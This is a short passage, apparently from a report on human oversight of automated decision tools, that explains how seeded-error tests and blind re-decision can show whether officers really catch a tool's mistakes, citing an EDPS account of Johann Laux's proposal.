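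Someone outside the team should therefore choose the errors and replace them regularly. The EDPS describes legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal to limit auditors' terms and publish the results of human oversight tests, which would make it harder for an organisation to hide a poor result. The deployer can also compare how many errors officers catch in seeded tests and in blind re-decision. If officers catch 90% of seeded errors but blind re-decision shows that they miss half of the tool's real ones, the seeded errors are too easy or the officers have learned to spot them.
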